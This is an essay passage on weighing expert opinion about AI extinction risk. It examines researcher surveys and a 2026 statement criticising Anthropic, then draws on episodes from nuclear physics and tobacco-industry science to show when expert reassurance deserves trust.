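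The list is unusually diverse. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that it includes Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signers "a rare coalition." Such diversity adds evidence because people with opposite biases are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason, which lowers r. If Soares and Verdon agree about Anthropic, a shared wish to stop AI can't explain it.

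But the signers may not mean the same thing by "safe." Soares thinks no company can build superintelligence safely with present methods, while others may mainly dislike Anthropic's lobbying. The broader the coalition, the more likely its members agree only on the wording. Several signers, including Verdon and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, also run their own technology companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) introduces the statement with "Experts agree," but the best-known signers include an economist, a law professor and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. These three can judge whether a company has kept its promises, but they have no special knowledge of self-improving software.

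None of the three lists includes a count of the people who saw the text and refused to sign, so the number of signatures can't show how common an opinion is. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* ("Just in Time for the IPO"), put the 2026 total at about 430 one day after publication, and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 within a week. The website has a form that anyone can fill in. Researchers at University College London found 165,226 people who had posted a paper in the main AI categories of one online repository in about four years. If only 1% of them believed something, an organizer could find 1,600 signatures for it.

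### What AI researchers say when somebody asks them

A survey improves on a letter because the people who run it choose whom to ask and can report how many didn't answer. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace co-founded. The group invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six conferences and journals in 2023. It received 352 replies (21% of those contacted), 738 (17%) and 2,778 (15%), respectively.

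All three surveys asked people to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* reports that in 2016 the median answer was 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an "extremely bad" one such as human extinction. The median for an extremely bad outcome has stayed at 5% since. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of respondents give very large figures, with one in ten putting the chance at 25% or more.

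In 2022 and 2023 the researchers also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," and randomly assigned each person one version of the question:

| Cause named in the question | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
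| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording affected forecasts about timing even more. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but those asked about every *occupation* gave even odds only by 2116.

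Ezra Karger and colleagues found the most extreme effect in a related study of college graduates. People who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" estimated the extinction risk to be nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that only one study has found this, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right, but any particular figure is hard to defend when a change of format can alter estimates so much. The surveys are better evidence that many AI researchers consider the risk non-negligible than that they put it at 5%.

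Critics have also objected to who took part in the survey and who ran it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers. He read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. (He later signed the statement on Anthropic.) Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI.

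If worried people were more likely to answer a survey, we can calculate how much that would distort the results. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supposed that the roughly 40% of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else. Their true share would then be about 18%. A smaller bias could change the median. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but if they were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true median would be below 5%.

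AI Impacts has good evidence against a large bias. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," it offered most people $50, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, so the figure was not produced by people who were already deeply worried. A threefold bias is therefore hard to believe, though a 1.4-fold bias is harder to rule out. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon."

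### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

Nature drew attention to a survey with an apparently opposite result, in which only about 3% of AI researchers named extinction as their main worry. The survey appears in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). They emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 replies, or 4.3% of the people invited. Their published response rate of 7.6% counts every survey that someone started. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand.

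No single worry dominated. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), while existential risk came to 3.4%. That last figure depends on how the coders defined the categories. Another 4.0% worried about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI, 1.6% about safety in general and 1.0% about human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, slightly more than malicious use, although some answers may be counted twice and not all of them concern a catastrophe. Karanam, who did most of the sorting in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, thinks extinction is a small part of what researchers worry about, but also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story."

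The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried most about misinformation, which is already happening, their median estimate would be 5%, yet none of them would name extinction as their greatest worry. The AI Impacts respondents were somewhat like this. In the same 2023 survey, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario listed.

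When a survey limits how many worries people can choose, every worry looks rarer than it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%. The other 73% may also consider AI-assisted cyberattacks dangerous, since they could choose only three risks.

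So the 3% isn't evidence that the other 97% consider extinction impossible, and a median of 5% doesn't mean that half of AI researchers live in fear. The surveys do refute the popular claims that nobody who understands AI takes extinction seriously and that extinction is what AI researchers mostly worry about. More respondents would make these findings about opinion more precise, but would do much less to show whether the opinions are correct. AI researchers attend the same conferences and read the same papers, so their errors are surely correlated.

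### Who ends up in the field

A survey can mislead even when everyone answers honestly, because worried and unworried people tend to choose different jobs. Suppose 1,000 students have seen the same evidence about AI, and 200 of them are worried. Of the worried students, 100 go into safety research, 40 into AI development and 60 into something else. Of the other 800, 10 go into safety research, 390 into AI development and 400 into something else. A later survey would find that 91% of safety researchers are worried and only 9% of developers, though nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind.

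A campaigner could cite the 91% and a company the 9%, but both figures reflect how people sorted themselves into the two groups. In this example, the developers' figure understates how worried the students were, and the safety researchers' figure overstates it by much more.

Real audiences can be just as unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Their median answer before the event began was about 50%, compared with 5% among that survey's researchers. The wording differed slightly and AI had improved since the earlier survey, but much of the gap probably came from who goes to such an event. Field's survey has a similar weakness, because most of its safety researchers came from one fellowship.

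The effect on AI developers is harder to predict than the student example suggests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such optimism can make people more worried, since those who doubt that AI will achieve much have little reason to fear it. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

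To correct for self-selection into AI research, a survey would have to include people who left the field or never entered it. AI Impacts and the London team both found their respondents through recent papers, so they mostly missed people who had quit because the research seemed too dangerous, or who had never started because the danger seemed like science fiction and the work seemed dull.

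## Nuclear physicists: reassurance from the best-qualified people

In September 1933, probably few nuclear physicists expected useful power from the atom. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea "moonshine" in public that month. Soon afterwards another physicist, Leo Szilard, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. People who distrust expert reassurance like to tell this story, but they usually oversimplify it.

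### What Rutherford said

Rutherford ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. In 1932 his colleague James Chadwick discovered the neutron there, and John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with a machine that fired protons at them. Newspapers predicted boundless energy. On September 11, 1933, Rutherford spoke about this work to the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

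Reports of the speech differ on how much Rutherford ruled out. The Times, quoted in the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that he called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power was talking moonshine. Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called such expectations "the merest moonshine." The version in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) limits the remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. But according to his biographer A. S. Eve, Rutherford also said that we were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

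The remark became stronger as newspapers repeated it. Two days later, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) reported in New Zealand that the hope of releasing the atom's energy had been "proved to be moonshine" by experiments. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) printed the same cable under the words "A Theory Exploded." Readers who trusted these reports on Rutherford's authority were trusting a stronger claim than some versions of his speech contain.

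His physical reasons were good. A proton that splits a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electron volts (a unit for the energy of single particles), far more than the proton brought with it. But the nucleus is a tiny target, and its positive charge repels protons. In a 1936 lecture Rutherford said that only about one proton in 100 million succeeded. At that rate, an experimenter using protons of one million electron volts would put in

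100 million × 1 million electron volts

for every 17 million he got back, or about six million times as much energy as he gained. Other projectiles also usually missed. Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, describes how Patrick Blackett photographed about 420,000 tracks of alpha particles passing through gas and found eight that had broken up a nitrogen nucleus.

Other scientists disagreed about how much this proved. Badash and colleagues report that the physicist Isidor Rabi and two American chemists accepted Rutherford's technical objections. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship." In 1935 Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in his Nobel lecture. A few weeks later Niels Bohr, also a Nobel laureate, said that the more physicists learned, the remoter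 the practical use of nuclear energy seemed.

### Szilard's chain reaction

Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Germany that spring, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls thinking about it as he waited to cross Southampton Row. He realized that if some element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

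A neutron chain reaction avoids Rutherford's objection. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel it, and each reaction releases the neutrons that cause the next, so nobody has to use energy to accelerate them. If every neutron leads to two more, the number doubles at each step. After about 80 doublings, it is roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but other physicists showed little enthusiasm. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that these physicists were not fools or unimaginative. The patent depended on a process that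 nobody had observed, and much of what it proposed was wrong. On December 21, 1938, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the idea work.

That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out why. A large nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid. An extra neutron can stretch it until the positive charges at the two ends push each other apart and it breaks in two, which releases about 200 million electron volts. The heavy fragments were likely to release spare neutrons, which Szilard needed.

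Other physicists had come close to finding fission years earlier. Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium in Rome in the mid-1930s, but he covered his samples with a thin sheet to block radiation he wasn't interested in, and the sheet also stopped the fission fragments. According to a physicist's account on the Nuclear Museum website, Paul Scherrer in Zurich detected the fragments from thorium but concluded that his Geiger counter was faulty.

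### Was Rutherford hiding what he thought?

*Advent calendar #23* quotes the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release the atom's energy. Jenkin suggests that Rutherford's public denials were "a quite deliberate policy" to disguise and postpone the prospect of a terrible new weapon.

Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said he hoped that nobody would learn to release the energy until people could live in peace. Around 1930 he took aside Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, and told him that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defense. In the same 1936 lecture in which he dismissed proton beams, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them with little energy.

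Other evidence counts against it. Badash and colleagues also quote a letter in which Rutherford told an old friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet," and that he slept soundly. He had no obvious reason to deceive a friend, though he seems to have written the letter well before Chadwick found the neutron. In a Web of Stories interview, a physicist who knew Szilard recalled Rutherford spending at least 20 minutes of a lecture calling believers in nuclear energy fools, which sounds more like irritation than policy.

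I doubt the evidence can settle what Rutherford privately believed. But if Jenkin is right, Rutherford would have denied the danger whether or not it was real, so his remark is even weaker as testimony.

The simpler defense is that Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. *Advent calendar #23* compares producing power with proton beams to making antimatter at CERN and burning it as fuel. Europhysics News (2011) likewise says that his remark is true of a single reaction and that a chain reaction changes that. This defense works for the narrower versions of the speech, but not for Eve's version, in which he said "ever."

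The story shows the limits of what Rutherford knew. People usually tell it to show that great experts are often wrong, but one case can't prove that. He had decades of practice and quick feedback, but only on reactions he could run. Nothing he had seen by 1933 depended on whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction, so he would have said much the same whether or not it could. The likelihood ratio of his remark on that question was therefore close to 1. His authority was good evidence that Cockcroft and Walton's machine would never light a house, but almost no evidence about what a different reaction might do.

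### Fermi's 10 percent

When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he wrote at once that it might lead to large-scale production of energy and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs," as quoted by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. That depended on whether fission could sustain a chain reaction. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter from the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project on the Nuclear Weapon Archive site, explains that some neutrons escape from the uranium and atoms absorb others without splitting. The reaction continues only if each fission releases enough neutrons to make up for these losses and split another nucleus. In January 1939 nobody had measured how many neutrons each fission releases. The modern figure is about 2.5 on average, so the reaction can lose 1.5 of them and still continue.

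Szilard wanted physicists to keep such results from Germany. He asked Rabi to speak to Fermi, who had moved to Columbia University, where Rabi worked. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him to explain, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and that by remote he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it."

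The story comes from Szilard, who recorded it about two decades later. He said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

One of Fermi's two possible mistakes was to put the probability too low, at 10%. On March 3, 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn needed only an afternoon to see that fission gave off neutrons, and in December 1942 Fermi himself ran the first reactor. Someone who had said 90% would have given the actual outcome nine times the probability he did. But one miss proves little, and he had reasons for doubt. Fission might have released too few neutrons, or the uranium might have absorbed too many. When he and Szilard tested uranium in ordinary water in the spring of 1939, the first arrangement they thought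 would work turned out to be unpromising.

*If Anyone Builds It* says the idea probably just felt crazy to Fermi, and asks what physical argument could have justified 90% confidence that it would fail. Some of Fermi's defenders suggest he reasoned from the fact that the Earth had not already exploded, as Rutherford did in the letter to his friend. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not.

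The other possible mistake concerns what to do about a 10% chance, and Fermi could have made it even if 10% was exactly right. Suppose that secrecy costs physicists 1 unit of lost progress, that a German bomb would do 1,000 units of harm, and that if a chain reaction is possible, secrecy lowers the chance of a German bomb by ten percentage points. The expected benefit of secrecy is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10

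which is ten times the cost. If the chance of a chain reaction were one in 10,000, the expected benefit would be 0.01 and secrecy would not be worth the trouble. So Rabi's reply is right about 10%, but it doesn't justify precautions against every disaster that someone can imagine. If Anyone Builds It makes the same qualification.

It also says that Fermi reconsidered, but by Szilard's account, Fermi disagreed with him and Edward Teller about secrecy and agreed to delay publication because they outvoted him. When Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its own results, Fermi insisted on publishing too. MIRI's *New report*, a summary of Grace's study of the episode, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

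### Would a bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists imagined a runaway reaction long before they knew how to start one. In 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested that the right detonator might turn the whole globe into helium. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston told the British Association that the chance of detonating all the water on Earth was "too remote to be considered seriously." Aston was right, but his listeners had little evidence for the claim beyond his word.

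In the summer of 1942 Teller raised a more specific fear with the physicists planning the American bomb. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

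A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. For each temperature, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed a rate near the highest they thought physically possible. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, by a factor of at least about 1.6. They added that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to come near the danger point.

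The margin of 1.6 came from a deliberately pessimistic estimate; it would be alarming if it had come from a best guess. The report also describes the argument as complex and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis, and it calls further work "highly desirable."

Rutherford had shown that one known method of getting energy out of atoms was hopeless. The discovery of fission overturned his forecast without contradicting any of his measurements. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put an upper limit on a reaction that nobody had measured. To overturn their argument, a critic would have had to find an error in one of its steps or a source of heat that it left out, and a competent physicist with the report could look for both.

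Few people had seen the report, however. It was secret and came out a year after the first bomb test. In 1945 nearly everyone on Earth depended on a calculation they had never heard of, made by people who wanted the project to continue.

American bomb designers made a serious mistake in a later calculation, in which they did not assume the worst. They expected the Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, to produce an explosion of about 6 megatons, because they assumed that the more common form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. It contributed a great deal, and the explosion reached 15 megatons.

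### The Atomic Energy Commission and fallout

Radioactive fallout from Bravo landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. On March 11 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the tests, announced that it had moved 236 islanders as a precaution and that all were well, with no burns. Many of those from Rongelap Atoll soon developed burns and lost hair. At the end of the month the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said the boat must have been well inside the danger area, but it had been outside. The boat's radio operator died that September.

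The AEC also reassured people who lived near its Nevada test site. Its 1957 booklet for them advised, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." The agency employed excellent scientists, and some of what it said was true. The radiation dose from fallout, averaged over the world's population, was small compared with the dose from natural sources.

That average did not reflect the exposure of a child in Utah who drank milk from a local cow. Radioactive iodine settled on pasture, cows passed it into their milk, and children's thyroid glands concentrated it. In the 1990s the National Cancer Institute reconstructed the doses across the United States, and an estimate based on its work put the number of extra thyroid cancers between 11,300 and 212,000.

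The AEC had an interest in keeping the public calm, because it built and tested the bombs as well as judging whether the tests were safe, and public alarm could have closed the Nevada site. Secrecy made that interest more harmful, since outsiders lacked the measurements to check what the AEC said. Its conduct was more informative than its booklets. After Eastman Kodak complained that fallout was fogging its film, the AEC agreed to tell the company about tests in advance, but it gave parents no comparable warning about fallout in milk.

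Outsiders eventually collected some evidence. Japanese scientists analyzed the ash from the Lucky Dragon, and a St. Louis group began collecting baby teeth in 1958 and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance from the tests. Until then, a Utah parent who knew the AEC had an interest in the tests had a good reason to ignore its reassurances, but not to treat them as evidence of danger.

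### From the atom to AI

Neither qualifications nor motives explain which of these reassurances proved correct. Rutherford was the best-qualified man in the world and had nothing to gain, but he was wrong. The physicists who ruled out the bomb igniting the atmosphere wanted to build it, and their conclusion was right. Unlike the AEC, they gave other experts the whole argument to check, and unlike Rutherford, they allowed for what they didn't know.

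If Anyone Builds It draws two lessons about drastic technological change from Szilard's story. The first is that even a renowned expert's initial intuitions are a poor guide to it, which Fermi's "Nuts!" supports. The second is that someone can occasionally see such a change coming before everyone else. Szilard did, but in 1934 he had no good evidence that a suitable reaction existed, and he gave up just as Hahn and Strassmann found one. Wellerstein wonders whether a visionary is just "a crank who later turns out to be correct." We remember Szilard because fission was discovered. Physicists whose schemes needed some other undiscovered reaction are mostly forgotten, so we can't infer from his success how often early warnings come true, or whether the present ones about AI will.

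MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published Grace's study partly to look for lessons about AI. The findings are fairly deflating, though an organization that warns of AI risk might have been expected to prefer a heroic story. Szilard's patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. The letter he and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee, but the committee does not seem to be why the American project later accelerated.

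The physics of 1946 is harder to apply to AI. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could set a limit on nitrogen reactions because they had well-tested laws for how hot matter loses energy. A comparable reassurance about AI would need laws that limit what any future system could do, including systems built by methods nobody has discovered, and no such laws exist. Even a correct argument that today's language models are harmless would not cover those methods, just as Rutherford's argument about proton beams did not cover other ways of releasing nuclear energy. This omission doesn't prove that AI is dangerous, since most things experts have failed to rule out never happen.

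Fermi's behavior may be the most useful precedent. According to If Anyone Builds It, he remained skeptical almost until he started the first reactor. Yet in 1939, before the technology existed, he held back his results for a few weeks while still thinking that Szilard was probably wrong. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% can likewise support precautions while expecting them to prove unnecessary.

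## Tobacco scientists: reassurance that was paid for

Unlike Rutherford, who had nothing to gain by calling atomic power moonshine, American cigarette companies had a great deal to gain when they told smokers, from 1954 on, that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful. They paid scientists whose work helped them say it. Critics of the AI industry often bring up tobacco because a court later examined the companies' files and compared what they said with what they knew. The industry also paid R. A. Fisher, one of the greatest statisticians of the twentieth century, whose argument in defense of smoking was strong enough that it had to be answered.

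### The evidence by 1954

Doctors rarely saw lung cancer before 1900, but by the late 1940s it was killing thousands of people a year in Britain. The British epidemiologists Doll and Hill (1950) named two main possible causes, tobacco and air polluted by car exhausts, tarred roads, gasworks and coal fires. Smoking had increased along with the disease, but they thought this could only be suggestive. The direct evidence came from small studies, such as a German one from 1939 that found only 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer.

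Doll and Hill ran a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Of 649 men in hospital with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men of similar ages with other diseases. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the cancer patients (647 to 2, compared with 622 to 27). Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar results in the United States the same year.

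A man who suspects that cigarettes made him ill may exaggerate how much he smoked, so these results were open to doubt. A cohort study avoids that problem by asking healthy people about their habits and then waiting to see who falls ill. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* describes how Doll and Hill collected smoking histories from 40,701 British doctors. When they first reported deaths among the older men, in 1954, 36 had died of lung cancer, and all of them had smoked.

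Accounts differ on when the link between smoking and lung cancer was settled. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* says that scientists considered it proven in 1954. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, dates the consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the 1964 report drew on 25 case-control studies and seven cohort studies, and in the cohorts smokers died of lung cancer at about 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. In January 1954, a company that said the link was unproven could find respectable scientists who agreed, but ten years later it could find very few.

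### The Frank Statement

In December 1953 the heads of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how they hired John W. Hill's public relations firm and how Hill convinced them that they would do better to support science than to shun it. The companies also agreed that none of them would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than anyone else's. Such advertising would have implied that smoking carried a risk. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009) quotes a planning memo under which no company would claim that filters or toasting made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what."

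On January 4, 1954, the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It appealed to unnamed "distinguished authorities" who said there was no proof that smoking causes lung cancer. The companies also wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," and promised to pay for research by scientists "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute."

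The new Tobacco Industry Research Committee made Clarence Cook Little its scientific director. Little was a geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had led a national cancer charity. The associate director, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of a research foundation that the sugar industry ran for a similar purpose, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. In 1955 Little told a television audience that nobody had found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, points out that the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in the smoke by the time they published the Frank Statement.

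Little may well have believed what he said, since he had studied inherited cancer in mice for decades and thought heredity mattered more than smoke. The companies had picked a man whose honest opinion suited them, so they did not have to ask him to lie.

### How to keep a question open

The historian Allan Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing conflicts of interest* that the campaign depended on giving academic scientists a financial tie to the industry. The industry began by funding real research, much of it competent. A sponsor can avoid an unwelcome answer by choosing the questions. Funding work on viruses, heredity or air pollution, for example, produces honest papers about causes of cancer other than cigarettes. Some grants were less subtle, such as the industry money that George Saiger, a statistician at Columbia University, received for a project meant to reduce the correlation between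 smoking and disease by adding variables.

The second step was to ask for more research. The request is hard to refuse, since scientists nearly always want more research, and it can be made however much evidence already exists. The third was to present the funded work as one side of a scientific controversy. The companies cited the scientists they paid as if those scientists were disinterested, and they sought out skeptics who were often not medical researchers. *Fake News* gives the example of Theodore Sterling, a mathematician and computer scientist who published an article in 1978 called "Does Smoking Kill Workers or Working Kill Smokers?"

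None of this required a false result. All but two of the 25 case-control studies in the Surgeon General's report found a statistically significant link. Suppose each honest study has a 10% chance of missing a link that exists, and a 95% chance of finding nothing if there is no link. A smoker who starts out evenly divided hears about two studies that found nothing. If he takes them for a random pair, the likelihood ratio is

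(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.011

and his belief that smoking causes cancer falls from 50% to about 1%. But if a company searched through 25 studies for two that suited it, it had about a 73% chance of finding them even with a real link, and was practically certain to find them without one. The ratio is then 0.73 and his belief should fall only to 42%. Both studies could be perfectly sound. The smoker goes wrong because he doesn't know how the company chose them, and he would go right back to near certainty if somebody told him about the other 23.

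Other industries copied the method or developed it themselves. *The science of spin* compares tobacco with coal, sugar, the pesticide maker Syngenta and a group of policy organizations that includes the Marshall Institute. All five attacked the design of inconvenient studies, recruited reputable people to defend their side and misrepresented data.

### What the companies knew

The US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two of their trade organizations in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. After a nine-month trial with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for fifty years. The appeals court upheld most of her ruling.

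| Subject | What the companies told the public | What the courts found that they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Nobody had proved that smoking causes it | Smoking causes it, which they accepted internally as fact |
| Nicotine | It is not addictive | It is addictive, and they designed cigarettes to keep it so |
| "Light" cigarettes | They are less harmful | Smokers compensate by puffing more, inhaling deeper or covering the air holes |
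| Research | Independent scientists run it | Company lawyers directed some programs toward favorable results |

The files also show what the reassurance was for. A senior Philip Morris executive wrote that it would give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking." The Tobacco Institute, the industry's main public voice, acknowledged internally that critics could accuse it of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes." Kessler also harshly criticized her own profession, writing in the introduction to her opinion (reproduced in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris*, 2006) that lawyers told scientists what research to do and not to do, and vetted their papers.

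The Department of Justice was a party to the case, so its summary of the findings is not neutral. But the companies' lawyer told the appeals court that they "haven't challenged" any finding of fact. Kessler also rejected the government's accusation that the companies had deliberately avoided feasible designs for a less hazardous cigarette. The profit motive would have supported every charge equally well, so she was evidently not reasoning from it alone.

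A smoker who concluded in 1954 that cigarettes cause cancer because the companies profited from denying it would have been right only by luck. Vaccine makers also profit from denying that vaccines cause autism, and their denial is true. Looking at who was paid could not have shown that smoking was dangerous, which Doll and Hill's study of doctors did, or that the companies knew it, which their own files did.

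### Fisher's gene

Fisher invented many of the methods that scientists use to design experiments and test their results. He smoked and consulted for the tobacco industry. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) collects letters and lectures from 1957 and 1958 in which he argued that a correlation between smoking and lung cancer had two possible explanations besides smoking causing cancer. The early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or some people might have genes that incline them both to smoke and to get cancer.

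Fisher had some evidence for the second idea. If genes influence smoking, identical twins should resemble each other in their smoking more than fraternal twins do. Among German men, 12 of 51 identical pairs had distinctly different habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. A critic objected that identical twins might copy each other. Fisher answered with British data, mostly on women, that included identical twins separated at or shortly after birth. Of the separated pairs, 4 of 27 differed, compared with 5 of the 26 raised together, so copying was a poor explanation.

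Fisher also noted that in Doll and Hill's own results, about 62% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the smokers without it. He wrote that anyone who took the correlations at face value should also believe that inhaling protects the lungs.

Jerome Cornfield, a statistician, and five colleagues published the best-known reply in 1959. They accepted for the sake of argument that a gene might be responsible and asked how strong its connection with smoking would have to be. Suppose the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k* and smoking does nothing. If a proportion *p₁* of smokers and *p₀* of non-smokers carry it, smokers will appear to have a risk

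(1 + *p₁*(*k* − 1)) ÷ (1 + *p₀*(*k* − 1))

times as high as non-smokers. This figure can never be larger than *p₁* ÷ *p₀*. The studies that Cornfield and his colleagues discussed put the risk for cigarette smokers at about nine times that for non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. In practice it would have to be more lopsided than that. With a gene that multiplies the risk by 20 and that 5% of non-smokers carry, 87% of smokers would need to have it.

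Fisher's twin data suggested that genes have some influence on who smokes, but he had no evidence of an influence nearly that strong. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes the conclusion that "no such agent has been found or suggested." The argument leaves open the possibility of such a gene, but it shows how much a defender of the gene would have to prove, and nobody came close to proving it.

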